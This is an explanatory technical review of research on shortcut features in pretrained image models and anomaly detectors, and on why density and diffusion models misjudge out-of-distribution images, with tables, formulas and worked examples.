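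This method needs no labels and no prior suspicion about which features the model uses. But a person still has to look at the maps and judge which features are irrelevant, and a few striking pairs don't show how often the problem occurs. To find that out, the researchers had to measure accuracy on images where the irrelevant feature no longer helped.

### Printed text on chest X-rays

The medical test used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the early pandemic, when COVID-19 scans were scarce, Kauffmann and colleagues combined X-rays from two sources and trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations of them. A public GitHub collection supplied 342 X-rays with COVID-19 and 193 without. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied another 2,597 without it, all taken before the pandemic.

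The classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of its accuracies on X-rays with and without COVID-19. Its false positive rate, the share of X-rays without the disease that it wrongly flagged, was 14%. On the GitHub images alone, balanced accuracy was 75.2% and the false positive rate was 40%. The classifier got all the NIH images right, but they came from a single hospital and looked much alike. The GitHub images came from many places, which is closer to how a detector would be used in practice.

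The 40% is 10 of only 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. But none of the 45 NIH test images caused a false alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two sources.

BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 X-rays to text printed on both. LRP maps showed that the classifier's negative answers relied on marks in the upper right corner of the image. NIH images made up 94% of the training examples without COVID-19, and the GitHub images had different marks. The classifier therefore often labeled GitHub X-rays without the disease as positive.

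This case shows that a faulty representation can lead to a faulty detector, but not that training without labels caused the fault. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't run a supervised network on the X-rays for comparison. The training data also made an image's source useful for classifying it, because every COVID-19 image came from GitHub.

### Trucks with logos and fish with people

The tests on ImageNet photographs do include a supervised network. One task was to tell apart eight kinds of truck, and the other 16 kinds of fish. The researchers trained linear heads on the representations of CLIP, SimCLR, BarlowTwins and an ordinary supervised network, all with the ResNet-50 design. Like SimCLR, BarlowTwins matches altered copies of a photograph, but it uses a different method to prevent all images from getting the same representation.

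Some of ImageNet's garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner. For the truck test, Kauffmann and colleagues pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test images, so that it no longer indicated the class. For the fish test, they used a detector to find photographs that included people, often an angler holding the catch. People appear much more often with some fish than with others, so the researchers reweighted the classes to reduce the imbalance.

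| Test images | CLIP | SimCLR | BarlowTwins | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks, original | 85.0% | 74.8% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Trucks, logo on every image | 80.5% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Fish, original | 86.5% | 82.2% | 83.1% | 86.2% |
| Fish, only images with people | 83.8% | 78.6% | 75.6% | 84.2% |
| Fish, only images without people | 82.5% | 78.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points, or 18 of the 400 images, and hardly affected the other models. The errors also fit the explanation. With the logo on every image, 55% of CLIP's mistakes were other vehicles classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

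BarlowTwins lost the most on fish with people, at 7.5 points, followed by SimCLR at 3.6. In over 70% of their mistakes on these images, these two models predicted one of the six fish that most often appear with people, such as coho and tench. The supervised network did so in 55% of its mistakes.

The supervised network lost only 0.6 points on trucks with logos and 2.0 on fish with people, but it fell to 81.9% on fish without people, the largest drop of any model on those images. It had the advantage of having learned these classes of truck and fish from ImageNet's labels. This may be why the result differs so much from Shi and colleagues' experiments, in which supervised networks kept less of the useful feature than self-supervised ones. Their training images contained a cue that always predicted the label, while many of ImageNet's fish appear without an angler.

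Training with labels also had a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. The supervised network's similarity maps matched trucks as wholes, without separating parts such as the wheels and the roof. This doesn't matter for naming trucks, but it might for a task that depends on one part.

### A better photograph and more missed defects

Factories often use anomaly detectors trained only on pictures of good products, because defects are rare and take many forms. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple one, D2Neighbors, which compares a picture with stored pictures of good products, pixel by pixel. For a new picture x and N stored pictures uⱼ, the strangeness score is

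o(x) = −(1/γ) ln[ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ ‖x − uⱼ‖²) ],

where ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels. This is a soft minimum, which means that the nearest stored pictures count most. The setting γ controls how strongly they dominate. With a single stored picture, the score is just the squared distance to it.

A model can check wooden boards by comparing each new photograph with one stored picture of a good board and adding up the squared pixel differences. The grain of a new board differs from the stored picture by 0.1 in each of 1,000 pixels, which adds 1,000 × 0.1² = 10 to the score. A scratch that changes 20 other pixels by 0.5 adds 20 × 0.5² = 5. A threshold of 12 therefore separates good boards, which score 10, from scratched ones, which score 15. If the factory switches to a smoother way of shrinking its photographs, which removes the grain from new pictures but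 not from the stored one, the grain's contribution halves to 5. A scratched board then scores 10 and passes as good.

| Board | Grain | Scratch | Score | Alarm above 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, old method | 10 | 0 | 10 | No |
| Scratched, old method | 10 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Good, new method | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |
| Scratched, new method | 5 | 5 | 10 | No |

The scratch is as visible as before, but the detector misses it because the score stays below the threshold without the grain.

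The same thing happened with real photographs. The researchers used MVTec-AD, a public set of factory images, and kept the five of its 15 categories in which D2Neighbors worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. They measured F1, which is high only if a detector catches most defects and most of its alarms are correct. The original resizing method copied single pixels from the large photograph, which left the small one grainy. When they switched to a method that averages neighbouring pixels, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. F1 fell most for wood, from 0.93 to 0.67, and hardly changed for pills.

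In the invented example, lowering the threshold to 7 would separate the boards again. Some of the loss on the real photographs may also come from an outdated threshold, which a developer could reset using new pictures of good products. But the developer would first have to notice that something had changed, and would have little reason to check if the detector was raising fewer alarms.

To find out what D2Neighbors was responding to, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts each image into wave patterns of different fineness and back. This leaves the score unchanged but lets LRP divide it among the patterns. Most of the real defects showed up in patterns of medium fineness. The finest patterns contained wood stripes, specks on pills and individual toothbrush hairs, and also added to the score.

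How a detector adds up differences also affects its scores. With plain differences instead of squares, the grain in the example would contribute 100 and the scratch 10. With fourth powers, the grain would contribute 0.1 and the scratch 1.25. On the real photographs, the version with plain differences fell furthest, from 0.93 to 0.74, and the version with fourth powers fell from 0.91 to 0.83. PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector that compares patches using a pretrained network, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. About three quarters of that drop came from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

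### Algorithm or data

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that these faults come less from the data than from the training algorithm and the model's structure. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in many of the crops that SimCLR and BarlowTwins have to match, so these networks can succeed without learning much about the fish. CLIP has to match images with their captions, and printed words or a recognisable face often help. D2Neighbors counts every pixel equally, so it can't learn that the grain of wood is unimportant.

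The argument is strongest for anomaly detectors. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compared three types of detector on the same factory photographs, in which the dataset's creators had marked the pixels of each defect. They measured how closely the pixels behind each detector's score matched the marked ones. On toothbrushes, a detector built on a deep network had an AUROC of 96.4% but scored only about 20% for matching the actual defects, where 100% is a perfect match. The three detectors were worst on largely different products, which suggests that each had its own structural weakness.

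For one of the three, a density model closely related to D2Neighbors, they also derived the weakness mathematically. In images with very many pixels, the distances to all the stored pictures become nearly equal, and the score is approximately

o(x) ≈ ‖x − x̄‖² + constant,

where x̄ is the average of the stored pictures. Any board whose stripes differ from the blurry average then looks strange, whether or not it is damaged.

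The argument is weaker for CLIP, because its training data also differs from that of the other models. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly 2 billion captioned images in LAION-2B, a web collection used to train other CLIP-type models. About 55% of the images contained text. Roughly 30% of caption words also appeared in the image, allowing for errors in the text-recognition software.

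They then trained models with CLIP's algorithm on different selections of 12 million image-caption pairs. A ResNet-50 scored 36.0% on ImageNet after training on a random selection, 40.9% when every image was free of text, and 12.9% when every image contained text. A larger model trained on 107 million text-free images gave a picture of a word and the word itself a similarity score of 0.16, against 0.32 for OpenAI's CLIP. It scored 52.6% on ImageNet, against 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but had trained on about a quarter as many images.

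The algorithm was the same throughout, so the data had a large effect. CLIP's loss rewards reading the text in an image only when captions repeat it. The fish test is better evidence for Kauffmann and colleagues' claim, because SimCLR, BarlowTwins and the supervised network all learned from ImageNet's photographs and still differed by several points. The result also fits Robinson and colleagues' finding that contrastive training can succeed without representing every feature.

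### How one fault reaches many systems

The linear classifier in the X-ray test shows how a fault gets passed on. Its output can take the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(x)·Φ(xᵢ) + θ,

where the xᵢ are the labelled training images and the numbers αᵢ and θ come from training on the labels. Each answer is a weighted sum of similarities. The labels change the weights, but the similarities come from the pretrained model. If printed text makes X-rays similar, it can influence a detector for COVID-19, another for pneumonia and a third for fractures, even if their developers never share any data.

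PubMedCLIP's flawed tendency to match text came from an earlier model, CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The article calls such widely shared models "a single point of failure".

Models for tissue slides show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten large pretrained models that developers use as a starting point for cancer detectors. All ten strongly represented which hospital a slide came from. When a classifier built on them got the type of cancer wrong, it was often because the slide resembled slides of another type from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital could be predicted from nine of the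 ten models with 93% to 99% accuracy.

The harm varies between models, and measuring a model's representations can help predict it. In *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), models whose representations depended more on biology than on the hospital lost less accuracy when a shortcut misled the classifier built on them.

### Repairs in the shared model

A developer can correct a fault in the final classifier, for instance by retraining the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. But every team that uses the pretrained model would have to repeat this for each new task, so Kauffmann and colleagues tried to repair the pretrained models instead.

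Researchers searched an early layer of CLIP for the feature maps (grids of numbers that record where a certain pattern occurs) that responded most to text, and removed them. Removing one map raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 83.8%. Removing five raised it to 85.0%, compared with 85.2% on the original photographs, so the logo then had almost no effect. With 20 removed, accuracy fell to 81.2% on both sets.

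With the new resizing method, blurring every image before training and again in use raised the F1 of the anomaly detector D2Neighbors from 0.80 to 0.93. It raised PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96, which was better than PatchCore's original 0.92. The blur suited these five products because their defects were mostly larger than the noise, but it could hide a hairline crack.

Removing a feature from a shared model can also harm someone who needs it. A developer who wants to recognise brands or read road signs, for example, would not want a version of CLIP without its text features. When Lin, He and colleagues pretrained another image-and-text model, BLIP, on images containing text instead of a random selection, its score on questions about writing in pictures rose from 15.4% to 19.1%, but its score on general questions about pictures fell from 71.1% to 68.9%.

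Neither repair fixes how the models handle fish. Deleting the features that respond to people would not create the fish features that SimCLR and BarlowTwins did not learn, so those models would probably need different training. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) takes that approach with tissue slides, fine-tuning ten pretrained models to depend less on which hospital a slide came from.

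### Captions and labels

One could object that CLIP and PubMedCLIP aren't strictly unsupervised, since they learn from captions that people wrote. The X-ray and truck results both depend on these models. SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which use no captions, were almost unaffected by the logos. Without the two caption-trained models, the only evidence on pretrained representations is the fish test, where the drops were 3.6 and 7.5 points, against 2.0 for the supervised network. The factory results don't depend on captions, but they come from D2Neighbors, a very simple detector, so they provide little evidence about large pretrained networks.

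The other objection is that supervised models have the same kind of fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes such faults as common in popular datasets and in medical tasks. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites earlier work in which some networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to detect COVID-19 did just as well when the lungs in the images were covered.

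The horse example also makes it harder to blame the data when supervised training goes wrong and the algorithm when unsupervised training does. A deep network fine-tuned on the same labelled pictures relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its answers. Both models were trained with the same labels, so the choice of model determined whether the tag mattered.

Faults can also spread from models trained with labels. Developers build on these networks too, as Azizi and colleagues did for medical images, and a shortcut in one could reach later systems in the same way. The unsupervised case is harder to check because the pretrained model has no task of its own. A team testing a horse classifier can collect horse photos without tags, but a team releasing a general image model doesn't know whether its users will sort trucks, fish or X-rays.

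## Density models that rate unfamiliar images as more likely

The factory detectors above measure how far a picture lies from stored pictures of good products. A density model, which gives every possible input a probability, could detect unusual inputs more generally. A system could decline to answer whenever that probability is very low. The probabilities of all possible inputs must add up to 1, so training that raises them for familiar images must lower them for other inputs, presumably unfamiliar ones.

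### Higher likelihoods for house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with three kinds of model. They trained each on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density (usually called the likelihood) it gave to images of house numbers from SVHN.

A PixelCNN predicts an image's pixel values one at a time and multiplies their probabilities. A variational autoencoder gives an approximate density. A flow model, such as Glow, transforms an image x by reversible steps into a list of numbers f(x) that should follow a standard normal distribution p_z. Its density is exact:

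log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
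| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

Each CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. A gap of 1.075 bits per value is therefore about 3,300 bits per image. On average, Glow gave an image of a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a photograph like those it had trained on.

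The PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder also rated the house numbers as more likely, as did one Glow model trained on faces and another trained on ImageNet. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and stopping training early wouldn't either. A plain grey image got the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

The method works in the reverse direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers. A developer who tested only this direction would conclude that the detector was reliable.

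### The same effect in a normal distribution

A much simpler model shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer fits a standard normal distribution to data with d = 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of an input x is

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values. For data with standard deviation s, that sum averages ds². The data's average log density therefore exceeds that of the training data by

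(d/2)(1 − s²).

With s = 0.5, this is 1,536 × 0.75 = 1,152 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit, about 1.44 bits). The model rates the narrower data as far more likely, even though it fits its own training data perfectly.

In the reverse direction, a model fitted to data with standard deviation 0.5 scores data with standard deviation 1 about 4,608 nats lower than the data it was fitted to. The same asymmetry occurs between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

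SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same averages as CIFAR-10's and vary less, so in Nalisnick and colleagues' phrase it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They approximated the effect for a restricted version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere. The average log-likelihood of SVHN then exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by about

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are the differences in pixel variance between the datasets, one for each colour. The α's depend on the model's parameters, and σ² is the variance of its normal distribution. Squares can't be negative, so no parameter values would reverse the order. The approximation is crude and doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, but lowering the variance by moving every pixel towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets there too, as the approximation predicts.

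### High density and low probability

In the normal-distribution example, inputs with half the standard deviation have a higher density than typical training inputs, but they almost never occur in the training distribution. Typical training inputs have a length ‖x‖ of about √3,072, or 55.4, while the narrower data have a length of about 27.7. The chance that a training input is that short is less than 1 in 10⁴²⁴.

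Shorter inputs have higher density but are rarer because they occupy far less volume. The volume at a given length is proportional to the length to the power d − 1, so halving the length shrinks it by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹, or about e²¹²⁹. The density rises by a factor of only e¹¹⁵², which leaves the shorter inputs about e⁹⁷⁷ times less probable overall. Similarly, if a biased coin comes up heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is too improbable to ever be seen in practice.

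Almost all the probability belongs to the typical set, which contains the inputs whose log density is close to average. An input x is in this set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution, known as its entropy, and ε is a small tolerance. For the standard normal, the typical set is a thin shell at a distance of about 55.4 from the centre. The centre itself has the highest density and lies far outside the set.

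In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues therefore proposed flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Their test averages −log p(x) over a batch of M images and flags the batch if the result is too far from the training-set average. They set the allowed difference by drawing many batches of ordinary held-out images, so that only about 1% of ordinary batches are flagged.

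When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten. It did badly on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's, flagging only about 20% of batches even with 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on faces, its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 photographs had almost exactly the same distribution as those for faces, so the test could not separate the two.

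The need for batches is a serious limitation. A hospital is more likely to receive one strange scan among many ordinary ones than ten strange scans together, and the ordinary scans would pull the batch's average back toward its usual value. In the example with the normal distribution, a single input would be enough, because the gap of 1,152 nats is about 29 times the standard deviation of the training data's log density. But the likelihoods of real photographs vary much more, partly because some photographs are plainer than others.

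### Subtracting an image's complexity

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured how plain an image is by how small a lossless compressor can make its file. Across a dozen datasets, the compressed size had a correlation below −0.9 with the likelihood from models trained on CIFAR-10. They also merged the pixels of random-noise images into larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose at every step until the image was a single colour.

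Their remedy subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension, from the model's own figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x).

A high S means a strange image. Suppose a model needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph of a dog and the compressor needs 4.5, so S is −1.0. For a house number, the figures might be 2.4 and 2.7, so S is −0.3. Both need fewer bits for the house number, but training on animals and vehicles has helped the model less with it, so its S is higher.

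The table shows AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. The PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| MNIST | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 62.1% | 86.3% | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
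| TinyImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |

The correction works on single images and nearly solves the cases that started the debate, but it does much less for photographs about as complex as CIFAR-10's own. Even the 73.6% on CIFAR-100 overstates how well it works, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the ones Glow had trained on. New CIFAR-10 photographs, which a detector should not flag, scored 61.8% by the same measure.

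### Entropy and likelihood ratios

The compressor is one example of a reference model. The likelihood-ratio method that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019 instead uses a second density model, trained on randomly altered copies of the training images. Both models are meant to learn the background of an image, such as the black area around a handwritten digit, but only the main model is meant to learn the digit. The score is log p(x) − log r(x), where r is the reference density, and a low score means the image is strange. Serrà and colleagues point out that this method requires the two models to capture the background equally well.

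Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain why such ratios might help. If images come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P is

E[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits Q, and is zero for a perfect fit. H(Q) is the entropy of the images and does not depend on the model. In the normal example, the narrower data lose 977 nats because they fit the model worse but gain 2,129 because their entropy is lower, which gives the same net advantage of 1,152 nats. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles, so they probably have lower entropy too.

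Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood cancels the entropy. The average score becomes

KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P),

which depends only on how well the two models fit the images. This can still go wrong if the reference R fits the unfamiliar images much worse than it fits the ordinary ones. The typicality test corrects only for the entropy of the training data, so it misses unfamiliar images whose poor fit and low entropy happen to offset each other.

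Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure how much entropy contributes, partly because entropy is hard to estimate for images. They also acknowledge an objection from Zhang and colleagues. If no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give every house number a density of zero. Real models don't, so some of the problem must come from how they fit the data.

### Features shared by all images

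The model's structure may explain part of that poor fit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem report that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2020 that flows learn generic features of images, which then dominate the likelihood. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in almost any picture, so a model that learns this can predict the pixels in a photo of a house number well without having seen one. Glow's results fit this explanation, since the model trained on CIFAR-10 needed only 0.33 bits per dimension more for house numbers than the model trained on them.

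The remedy is to change the flow's design so that it can't rely as much on nearby pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues reported better detection after changing which pixels a flow uses to predict the others. This applies only to flows built in a particular way, and PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders have the same problem, so it isn't a complete answer.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

Even if a developer could remove every error of fit, the density would still depend on how the data are written down. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, base their argument on the rule for changing variables. If y is a reversible function of x, then

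p_Y(y) = p_X(x) · |dx/dy|.

Suppose each image has a single brightness value x between 0 and 1, with density p(x) = 2x, so bright images are more common. If we store the cube of the brightness, y = x³, instead, we lose no information, because the cube root recovers x. But the density of y is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which is higher for dark images.

| Image | Density of x | Density of y = x² | Density of y = x³ |
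|---|---|---|---|
| Dark (x = 0.3) | 0.6 | 1 | 2.22 |
| Bright (x = 0.9) | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

All three columns describe the same images exactly, but a detector that flags low densities would pick the dark image in the first column, neither image in the second, and the bright image in the third. The probability of a range of images doesn't change. For example, brightness between 0.85 and 0.95 has a probability of 18% in every column.

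Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector's output shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and they construct cases where it does even under strong restrictions on the distribution. They conclude that developers need to state what they assume about unusual inputs. A likelihood ratio avoids the dependence, because changing coordinates from x to y multiplies both densities by the same factor, |dx/dy|, which cancels. But the developer still has to choose the reference model, which amounts to an assumption about what unusual inputs look like.

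### The remedies on one flow

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested several remedies with the same type of flow, ResFlow. The table gives AUROC for single images, with the training data named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, faces | Faces, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.6% | 99.7% | 63.5% | 58.2% | 97.9% |
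| Typicality | 88.7% | 99.4% | 36.3% | 60.8% | 96.9% |
| Complexity | 79.4% | 99.1% | 62.5% | 57.4% | 34.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 85.1% | 96.4% | 70.2% | 18.3% | 8.7% |

Every remedy worked on the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair, but none was reliable on all five pairs. Plain likelihood had detected clothing almost perfectly with a model trained on digits, but the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio ruined that detection. A developer who doesn't know whether the unusual inputs will be simpler or more complex than the ordinary ones can't tell which score to use.

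Kim and Yoon's own method tries to correct the entropy directly. They first showed that adding faint noise to the SVHN images alone, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, was enough to bring AUROC close to 100%. In practice nobody knows which images to add noise to, so their method adds more noise to images that look less like the training set. The standard deviation of the noise is

(1 − λ)α,

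where λ is the image's similarity to the closest training image and α sets the overall strength. The flow then scores the noisy image by its likelihood. The similarity comes from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet.

This raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 99.2% and gave at least 92% on all ten pairs tested. But the similarity λ alone scored 99.5% on that pair, and it matched or beat the full method on nine of the ten. A version that gave the flow only the noise, without the image, did about as well. So on these tests, nearly all the useful information came from the pretrained network, which had learned from ImageNet's labels.

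Kim and Yoon suggest that the flow helps when similarity is less informative, though they don't claim to beat similarity alone. They tested this by replacing λ with random values that separated ordinary from unfamiliar images only moderately well, with an AUROC of about 76%. Adding the flow raised the AUROC to between 78% and 82%. But the model in this test had trained on SVHN, where its plain likelihoods already scored more than 99%. With a weak similarity measure, the added noise made the detector much worse than leaving the images unchanged.

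### Detectors built on diffusion models

Diffusion models provide another way to score how unfamiliar an image is without using labels. These models learn to remove noise from training images. A developer adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A model trained on faces should restore faces better than house numbers.

This score can also rank familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order, as Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove for an ideal denoiser in *DUO*. They split the difference in error between the two kinds of image into two parts. The first comes from the mismatch between the distributions and always makes the error higher for unfamiliar images. The second depends on how easy each kind is to denoise, so it can favour either. If unfamiliar images are simple enough, the second part outweighs the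 first and they get the lower error.

Suppose the training data contain only the values −1 and +1, equally often. Under heavy noise, the noisy input carries little information about the original value, so the output that minimizes expected squared error is close to 0. The squared error is then close to 1 for the training values but close to 0 for an unfamiliar input of exactly 0. Under light noise, the training values correctly get the lower error, because the denoiser recovers −1 and +1 almost perfectly and moves the 0 towards one of them.

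The unfamiliar 0 can also be detected because it lies halfway between the two training values, where a small change to the input changes the denoiser's guess most. DUO therefore combines the reconstruction error with a measure of sensitivity. It shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and records how much the output of one of the network's intermediate layers changes.

Javid and colleagues compared DUO with other detectors on 12 pairs of datasets. Of the detectors in the table, DDPM-OOD uses reconstruction error, DiffPath uses the path a diffusion model takes to turn an image into noise, and EigenScore uses the denoiser's uncertainty.

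| Detector | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, faces | SVHN, faces | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model's likelihood | 54.5% | 55.8% | 48.4% | 63.6% | 58.4% |
| DDPM-OOD | 94.4% | 61.8% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 81.7% |
| DiffPath | 72.9% | 55.4% | 88.7% | 32.8% | 78.4% |
| EigenScore | 81.0% | 88.0% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 83.8% |
| DUO | 98.6% | 87.6% | 54.4% | 99.6% | 89.7% |

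DUO had the best average and took 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. It distinguished larger photographs of human faces from animal faces and microscope images with an average AUROC of 99.9%. But with a model trained on CIFAR-100, it barely did better than guessing on faces. DiffPath did well on that pair, but when trained on house numbers, it rated faces as less strange than house numbers. Subtracting complexity from the likelihood had worked well with Glow, but with a diffusion model it scored only 54.0% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

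DUO uses no labels and no examples of the unusual inputs it has to detect. It needs a diffusion model trained on ordinary data, which Javid and colleagues acknowledge is a problem when such data are scarce. It also needs a held-out set of ordinary images to choose its settings. To pick the layer, it rotates and flips those images and uses the results as stand-ins for unusual images. This makes sense for faces, but it may work less well in pathology, because an upside-down tissue slide is still ordinary.

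## Detecting unknown classes without labels

The density models above mostly had to distinguish between datasets, such as house numbers and photographs of animals and vehicles. A new class can also look much like the known ones, as when a new disease appears in a familiar kind of scan. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that training without labels can make such a class impossible to detect, whichever detector a developer adds afterwards.

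### The label blindness theorem

In the theorem, an input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The unlabelled training task, such as matching altered copies of an image, needs only x₁. The label y₂ depends only on x₂. Training produces a representation z that minimises

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁),

where y₁ is the correct answer to the training task. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how many bits of uncertainty about b disappear once a is known. The first term penalises everything z retains about the input, and the second rewards what it retains about the task, with β setting the balance. The theorem also requires z to be sufficient, which means that it keeps everything the input contains about y₁. It then follows that

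I(x₂; z) = 0 and I(y₂; z) = 0.

The representation has no information about the label, a condition that Yang and colleagues call label blindness.

The proof compares all the sufficient representations. They contain the same amount of information about y₁, so the second term of the loss is the same for each. If z is a fixed function of x, the first term equals the entropy H(z), the average number of bits z takes up. That splits into

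H(z) = I(x₁; z) + H(z | x₁).

The first part can't fall below what the task needs. The second part counts the bits in the representation that x₁ doesn't determine, which can only come from x₂. Removing those bits lowers the loss without hurting performance on the task, so the best representation contains none of them.

Yang and colleagues use facial expressions as an example. SimCLR may be able to match two copies of a photograph by recognising the face, whatever its expression. When they mapped which parts of a photograph most affected one SimCLR network, they found that the areas that usually show expression, such as the eyebrows and mouth, had little influence.

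Suppose a collection shows eight people with four expressions each. Identifying the person takes three bits and identifying the expression takes two. If the training task depends only on the person, a three-bit representation is enough. A five-bit representation that includes the expression has a loss two bits higher.

Choosing which expressions to train on doesn't help, because the choice depends only on x₂ and leaves x₁ as varied as before. Known and unknown expressions then have the same distribution of representations, so any strangeness score computed from z has an AUROC of 50%.

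### A little information about the label

Real features are rarely independent. For cases in between, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can name a label from limited information. With K possible labels and an error rate e,

h(e) + e log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

With four equally likely labels, H(y) is 2 bits. If z has no information about the label, the left side must reach 2, which happens only at e = 75%, the error rate of guessing. If z has one bit of information, the left side must reach only 1, so the error is at least about 19%. The error can be much higher, since a representation that shows only whether the label is among the first two or the last two also provides one bit but leaves an error rate of 50%.

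The inequality applies to naming the label. Detection only requires deciding whether an input belongs to a known class, so these percentages don't convert directly into AUROC.

### Holding out classes from one dataset

Yang and colleagues introduced adjacent OOD detection to look for label blindness in practice. They hold out a random quarter of a dataset's classes, train on the rest, and test whether a detector can pick out images from the held-out classes. They repeat this with three random splits.

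Benchmarks that pair two different datasets can hide the failure. A network that represents who is in a photograph but not their expression can distinguish a face from a truck. SimCLR with a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance from similar training images, had an AUROC of 99.7% when the known images were faces and the unfamiliar ones came from CIFAR-10. When the known images were cars or food, its AUROC was 98.1% and 99.8%, respectively.

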